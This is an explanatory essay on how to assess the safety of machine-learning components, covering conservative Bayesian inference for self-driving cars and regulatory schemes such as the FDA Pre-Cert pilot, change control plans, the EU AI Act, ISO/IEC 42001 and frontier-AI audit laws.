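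The definition is coherent, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify a high value of P for a detector working alone. Suppose the camera takes five images of each pedestrian before the car has to brake, and the detector misses 7% of pedestrians in each image. If the errors were independent, the detector would miss a pedestrian in all five images about 1.7 times in a million, and its chance of avoiding this over 100,000 encounters would be only about 85%. Errors in successive images are also unlikely to be independent. If the detector always missed one kind of pedestrian, and one pedestrian in 1,000 was of that kind, it would almost certainly miss at least one pedestrian in all five images over 100,000 encounters.

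The reply is stronger for a car that has protection besides the learned component. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that self-driving cars normally include safety subsystems with fairly simple tasks, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. If these subsystems do not use machine learning, engineers can verify them by conventional methods and may have good reason to think them fault-free. The process evidence then supports confidence in the subsystem, and the car's safety depends less on the learned component.

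Some tasks are difficult to assign to a simple subsystem. SMIRK's radar could trigger the brakes for every object in the car's path without using the neural network. The car would miss fewer pedestrians but would also brake hard for traffic cones, which is dangerous too.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can also accept that the component may have faults and ask how confident to be that its failure rate is low enough. Bayesian inference calculates this confidence by combining the test results with the assessor's beliefs before the test, known as the prior. The assessor usually has to state how probable each possible failure rate is. Few people can justify such a detailed prior, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

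Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports. It then considers every complete prior consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao and colleagues apply it to deaths caused by self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The developers aim for a car 100 times safer than that. Before road testing, the assessor believes with probability θ that they have achieved this goal. The assessor also accepts that no car can be perfectly safe, since a tyre may fail on a motorway. If ε is the goal, p is the limit that the car has to meet, and the car has driven n miles without a death, the lowest justifiable confidence that it meets the limit is:

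θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The table shows how many miles the car must drive without a death to justify 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10%, 90% and the classical method, which uses no prior. The other figures follow from the formula.

| Belief beforehand that the developers met their goal | Miles without a death |
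|---|---|
| None stated (classical method) | 275 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets the goal can accept it after a quarter of the classical distance. One who is only 10% sure needs far more than the classical distance, because the method includes that weak belief in the calculation. Confidence also means something different in each method, so the comparison is of how much driving each would require in practice.

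The last row shows the substitution claim in numbers. An assessor who is already 95% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs no road tests to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe. The mathematics is correct, so any objection must be to how the assessor became 95% sure.

Zhao and colleagues would base the belief on history. An assessor would find what fraction of similar systems, with similar verification, turned out to be free of safety faults, then reduce that figure somewhat to be cautious. A stable correlation is enough, but the assessor needs records of similar systems, and nobody has published them for learned components.

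The alternative is expert judgement. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe how experts might combine their view of a team's competence and engineering process with any early test results to arrive at a probability. Salako and Muhammad accept that this will not produce a single correct value, and recommend checking whether the conclusion changes across the range of defensible values. In the table above it changes a great deal, as two assessors who put θ at 50% and 90% would differ by about 200 million miles.

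A strong prior can increase the testing needed after a single failure. Suppose the car has caused one death, and the assessor, who was 90% sure beforehand that it met the goal, wants 95% confidence that it causes no more than 4.12 deaths per billion miles. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles, while a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion. In the conservative method's worst case, the car is either so safe that a death was almost impossible or not safe enough, so the death makes it much more likely that the car is not safe enough.

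Salako and Muhammad found a more extreme version for a classifier that decides whether to override a self-driving car. The classifier can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. The assessor believes that it cannot be perfect and is 90% sure that its total failure rate meets the developers' goal. But these beliefs allow that a good classifier might never make one of the two kinds of error. If the classifier then makes a single error of that kind, the lowest justifiable confidence falls to zero and stays there, however many successes follow.

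Confidence can recover if the assessor also has evidence that neither kind of error has a rate below some tiny minimum, but it may do so slowly. In one example, the classifier makes an error after about 900 billion correct decisions and then needs about ten trillion more to restore confidence. An assessor who recorded the failure without noting its type would wrongly conclude that about a thousandth as many were enough.

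**After an update.** Developers often change a car's software during testing, and they usually believe that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much that belief is worth when the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to pass:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
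| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. The assessor strongly believed that the old version met the developers' goal, but has only this weaker belief about the new one. Good records of what the developers changed could justify raising the 80% to 99%, which would save about 150 million miles. For a retrained network, the records would have to justify that confidence even though models from the same training procedure can behave very differently.

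Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to tests in which one failure may make the next more likely. Salako and Muhammad show that, for their classifier, any doubt that the tests are independent makes the lowest justifiable confidence rise at first as successes accumulate and then fall, eventually to zero. This happens because a very long run without failures begins to suggest that the test conditions were easy. More testing of the same kind cannot remove that suspicion, but evidence about how the testers chose the conditions might reduce it.

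### A process record and a test together

A smaller example shows how the two kinds of evidence combine for a single detector. In the earlier example of 1,000 teams, a detector had an 82% chance of being good if its team used the rigorous process and a 58% chance if not. Suppose an engineer now runs a test that every good detector passes, along with 5% of bad ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a detector is good after it passes is:

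prior / [prior + (1 − prior) × 0.05]

| | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with the process | 82% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Team without the process | 58% | 96.5% | 0% |

The test reduces the gap between the two detectors' probabilities of being bad from 24 percentage points to 2.4. A buyer who needed to be 95% sure that a detector was good could accept either. But the detector from the team without the process is still about three times as likely to be bad, at 3.5% compared with 1.1%. If a bad detector could kill someone, that difference may justify asking about the process even after a good test result.

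If both detectors pass the same test, the first is still more likely to be good, as long as bad detectors from both groups are equally likely to pass. Before the test, the odds of being good are 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6 to 1, for the first detector and 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4 to 1, for the second. A pass multiplies both odds by 20, so the first detector's odds remain about 3.3 times as high.

The ranking reverses if the direct evidence for the second detector is more than 3.3 times as strong as that for the first. If only the second detector takes a test that 5% of bad detectors pass, and it passes, its chance of being good rises to 96.5%, compared with 82% for the untested first detector. A cruder test would also reverse the ranking, as long as fewer than about 30% of bad detectors could pass it. If both detectors have passed the 5% test, the second can overtake the first by passing a stricter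 test that fewer than about 1.5% of bad detectors could pass.

Doubts about the first detector's test can have the same effect. If its test data leaked, any detector would have passed. The second detector becomes the better choice if the chance of a leak is more than about 12% and its own test is sound. Evidence that testers kept the data separate can therefore matter more than the record of the rest of the process.

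The assumption that bad detectors are equally likely to pass, whichever team built them, may also be wrong. A rigorous team probably corrects the obvious faults, so its bad detectors may have rare faults that a test can easily miss. If more than about 16% of them passed, compared with 5% of other teams' bad detectors, a detector that passed would be less likely to be good if it came from a rigorous team, even though a larger share of that team's detectors are good overall. An engineer could check this only by recording which detectors from both kinds of team fail in service.

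## Where regulators have let process stand in for review of the product

A regulator may have to approve hundreds of products a year, from companies that want to change them every few weeks. Appraising a company once, instead of reviewing each of its products, could save both sides a lot of work. American regulators have tried this with medical software, and other schemes use parts of the idea. Most of these schemes still require someone to test the product, but often nobody outside the company has to see the results before release.

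### The Precertification pilot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews medical devices one at a time, under a legal framework that dates from 1976. A company with a moderate-risk device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If nothing comparable exists, the company can make a De Novo request, and the FDA reviews the device and creates a new category for it.

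In 2017 FDA recognised that this system did not suit software, which developers build in short cycles and can update after release. In July it launched the Software Precertification pilot. An FDA official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, said the aim was more continuous oversight, drawing on what the agency could learn about the organisation as well as the product.

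*FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, from FDA Law Blog, describes a plan with four parts. FDA would appraise the company's "organizational excellence", decide whether a particular product needed a review before sale, carry out a shortened review if it did, and use data from patients and clinics to check that the product continued to perform well. Skipping the review would come close to letting a good process replace direct evidence about the product, although monitoring would supply such evidence once people were using it.

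The agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), lists twelve elements of the appraisal, including leadership, staff, risk management, version control and testing. FDA staff visited companies or met them remotely, and spoke to people in engineering, clinical affairs, customer service and human resources. They found that some companies could show they had followed their documented processes, while more mature ones could point to occasions when their own measurements had led them to improve a process or make a device safer.

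The FDA collected 250 indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (reversions to an earlier release). It found that indicators of whether processes worked over time were more informative than written procedures alone. Complaints and defects are direct evidence about a company's earlier products, so using them to appraise the company is like judging a bolt supplier by its past deliveries. But a company with few complaints about its sleep tracker has not shown that it can build software to detect heart-rhythm disorders.

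One of the pilot's stated premises was that using appropriate processes rigorously and consistently results in safe and effective software. The pilot was too small to test this and had no comparison group of companies with weaker processes. FDA chose only nine participants, including Apple, Roche and the non-profit Tidepool. US paperwork law requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before collecting identical information from ten or more organisations.

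### The comparison with ordinary review

FDA tested the approach in two ways. In retrospective tests, staff asked whether an appraisal and a shortened review would have given them enough information about products the agency had already reviewed. In prospective tests, companies volunteered new De Novo requests, and FDA compared its ordinary review of each with a "mock" package prepared under the new approach. Only the ordinary review counted towards the decision.

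*FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot* (Mulero, 2019) reported the agency's view that the retrospective tests supported streamlined review. The 2022 report is more guarded. Reviewers could work with a bare statement that a company was precertified, which they would accept without looking further, or with a detailed account of the appraisal, which they would study alongside the device. A high-level summary raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal.

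The reviewer saves the most time with the bare statement but has to take the company's competence entirely on trust. The detailed account gives the reviewer something to judge, but studying it for every device uses up some of the time that the appraisal was supposed to save.

The comparison also had a limited goal. An archived FDA page, *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, describes it as showing that the new approach yields information of the same quality as the traditional one. If it had succeeded, reviewers could have relied on either approach. FDA could have learned whether patients were equally safe only by following devices approved each way after they went on sale, and it approved none under the new approach.

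### Why FDA did not go on

FDA said it stopped because the approach was not practical under its existing legal powers. McCarty (2022) reported in *FDA's pre-cert pilot for SaMD falters over lack of statutory authority* that the agency admitted its lack of authority had compromised the pilot itself. FDA could not require participants to provide more than the law already demanded. They volunteered a good deal, but FDA found it hard to turn nine companies' different records into one consistent method. The limits on participants and on the type of application also left few devices to test.

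The De Novo route created another legal problem. When FDA grants a De Novo request, it sets "special controls", which are rules for that device and any later device that claims to be equivalent. If FDA had approved a device partly because its maker had passed an appraisal, it would have had to write rules specific to the pilot, and those rules would also have applied to competitors that had never taken part.

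Congress could remove all these obstacles by changing the law, but the gaps in the evidence would remain. FDA had deliberately begun the appraisals without fixed criteria to avoid constraining the design too early, and the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. Better criteria might solve that. The agency also could not yet identify a group of low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

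FDA's most important finding was that appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. FDA considered these reviews especially valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. Its wording leaves open the possibility that an appraisal might be enough for some moderate-risk devices, but it did not say which ones.

Supporters can reasonably argue that the pilot never gave the idea a fair trial. Silverman, a former head of device compliance at FDA, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* for reviving it with more support from Congress. FDA still wanted new legislation when it closed the pilot, but it had in mind a more modest change than letting appraised companies skip review. An appraisal would cover what a company's products have in common, such as version control, and reviewers would concentrate on clinical performance, cybersecurity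 and anything else specific to the device.

There is a strong practical case for that division of labour. A company with ten products would not have to describe the same version-control system ten times, and reviewers would have more time for the clinical data. The remaining objection is that an appraisal provides little evidence about a new product if the engineers who were assessed have since left, so FDA would have to keep monitoring the company, as it intended to do.

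### Change control plans for medical AI

In December 2022, three months after the pilot's final report, Congress did give FDA a new power, but for a narrower purpose. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, as retraining a model easily could. Under the new law, the manufacturer can skip that step if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan that FDA has already authorised.

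FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, give the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. The December 2024 edition has the same three parts and divides the method, called the modification protocol, into four components.

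Suppose an app helps doctors to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs from one type of camera. The manufacturer expects to retrain the model so that it also works with newer cameras. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible content for the app | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The new cameras and the performance the app must reach with them | Specification |
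| Protocol: data management | How staff will collect and label images and keep the test images separate | Process |
| Protocol: retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and how | Process |
| Protocol: performance evaluation | The updated model must detect at least 90% of melanomas in a specified test | Acceptance test on the updated model |
| Protocol: update procedures | How the company will release the update and inform users | Process |
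| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the planned changes, and ways to reduce the risks | Analysis made in advance |

Such a plan differs from precertification because it requires an acceptance test of the particular model that the company intends to release. This matters because retraining runs under the same protocol can produce different models. FDA recommends that the test data be independent of the training and tuning data and generally come from different sites. If the updated model fails to meet the acceptance criteria, the change is not consistent with the plan, and the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

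A change control plan does not replace direct evidence with process evidence, because FDA has reviewed the original device and the manufacturer has to measure each new version. But FDA does not examine the new results before patients are exposed to the update, so it has to trust the manufacturer to run the agreed test properly and abide by the result.

The practical argument is strongest for devices that need frequent updates. Without the plan, a manufacturer that made a significant change every month would need twelve authorisations a year, and patients might have to use an inferior model while FDA reviewed each change. Even with a plan, some modifications still require a new submission, and the guidance explains when (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

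Critics of such plans can point out that repeated testing makes an acceptance test easier to pass by luck. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing, and the manufacturer trains 20 inadequate candidates and tests each one on fresh images. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Reusing one set of test images creates a different problem, because developers gradually learn which choices score well on those images. A good protocol would limit the number of attempts and require the manufacturer to record the failures. Such process rules can protect the value of a test, as the support claim suggests.

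A badly chosen criterion could also allow a slow decline. If it allows each update to detect one percentage point fewer melanomas than the previous version, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 92% to 82%. Comparing every update with the version that FDA originally reviewed would prevent this. Congress chose that baseline for cases where another company claims that its device is equivalent to one with a plan. The company must compare its device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

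### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for two groups of "high-risk" AI systems. The first is systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and biometric identification. The second is AI in products, such as lifts, that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own approval rules, so the procedures below would not apply to a pedestrian detector in a car.

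Nobody has to comply with the high-risk requirements yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Until then, any judgement about how well the regulatory system works has to rest on its design.

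Article 17 of the Act regulates the development process. It requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to run a quality management system with written procedures for design, data management, testing, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. Article 15 requires the system itself to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain that level throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use.

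Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold. The article on risk management requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The Act therefore requires direct evidence but usually lets the provider decide how good the result has to be. A company selling software that ranks job applicants could choose a lenient threshold and defend it as appropriate, although its customers would see the accuracy it declared.

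Before a high-risk system goes on sale, someone has to assess whether it meets the requirements. In some cases the assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for such work.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | The provider, by internal control |
| Biometric systems | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards; otherwise a notified body |
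| AI in products that already need an outside assessment | The assessor under the existing product law, who also covers the AI requirements |

Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system against Article 17. It also examines its own technical documentation, including test results, to decide whether the AI system meets the other requirements, and checks that its design process matches that documentation. The test results are direct evidence about the system, but no outsider has to review them before the system goes on the market.

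A notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation for the particular AI system. It can obtain the training and test data and ask for further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It can access the trained model only if other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. After approval, it audits the quality management system periodically and may test the AI system again.

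The Act's preamble gives a practical reason for relying so heavily on internal control. Existing certifiers had experience in product safety, but the listed uses involve different kinds of risk, so lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least for an initial phase. Requiring it for every hiring tool in Europe could have created a long queue for certifiers with little experience of judging such tools.

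The objection to letting providers assess their own products is that they stand to profit from a favourable verdict. Providers have a reason to be honest, because authorities can later demand the documentation and order them to correct or withdraw a system. But authorities may not find a defective hiring tool until it has rejected thousands of suitable applicants. A well-documented process may help them discover what went wrong, but it will not undo the harm to those applicants.

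The Act also has a counterpart to FDA's change control plans. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the time of the first assessment do not count as substantial. FDA reviews the plan for a medical device in the United States, whereas the provider of a hiring tool under internal control writes the plan, approves it and judges whether later changes comply with it.

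### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A company can also seek voluntary certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. The organisation has to assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people, audit itself and correct the weaknesses it finds. An outside certification body examines records, interviews staff and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

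The certificate records the auditors' finding that the organisation's management system met the standard, within a stated scope, at the time of the audit. A buyer needs to read the scope because it may cover only one department or group of products. The organisation may also leave out some of the standard's listed controls if it justifies doing so.

It does not certify that any particular AI system is accurate, safe or lawful. Under one control, the organisation defines how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and auditors can check that it did so and followed its own rules. But the standard sets no minimum accuracy, and auditors do not have to run a model. A company whose rule was to release any pedestrian detector that missed fewer than 20% of pedestrians could follow that rule perfectly with a detector that missed far more than SMIRK's limit of 7%. A good auditor might question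 the reasoning behind the 20%, but would not be measuring the detector.

Under the rules for certification bodies, a company may not use the mark in a way that implies its product has been certified. The certificate also does not by itself show compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality management standard for that article.

The certificate is still useful to a buyer with many suppliers, because one audit can replace dozens of questionnaires about who is responsible for AI, how the company handles complaints and whether it keeps records of its tests. The buyer can then ask for the test results of the product it wants. A buyer that didn't ask because the supplier was certified would be using the certificate in place of direct evidence, and the standard was not written for that purpose.

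### Audits of frontier AI developers

Lawmakers have recently begun to apply process review to the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from 2028 the auditor must report whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls, but does not have to test a model. The developer must explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so outside tests may take place, but the developer designs the arrangements for them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits as safety audits "of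 frontier AI models". Cooley (2026) is closer to the text in describing a shift towards making companies demonstrate that their risk-management processes work as intended.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a similar focus. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement between the president and six companies. An independent auditor or evaluator will work with each company to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems function as intended. An evaluator might well run a model to check this, for example by sending it dangerous requests to see whether the filters stop them. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no single testing method and no government-appointed auditor. The practical case for both schemes is that one audit of a company's controls can cover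 several models. Developers release models faster than public agencies could review them, and few people outside the companies have the necessary skills. The objection is that the controls can work as intended while the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities are too lax, and that a model released a month after the audit may behave in ways that neither the company nor the auditor has seen.
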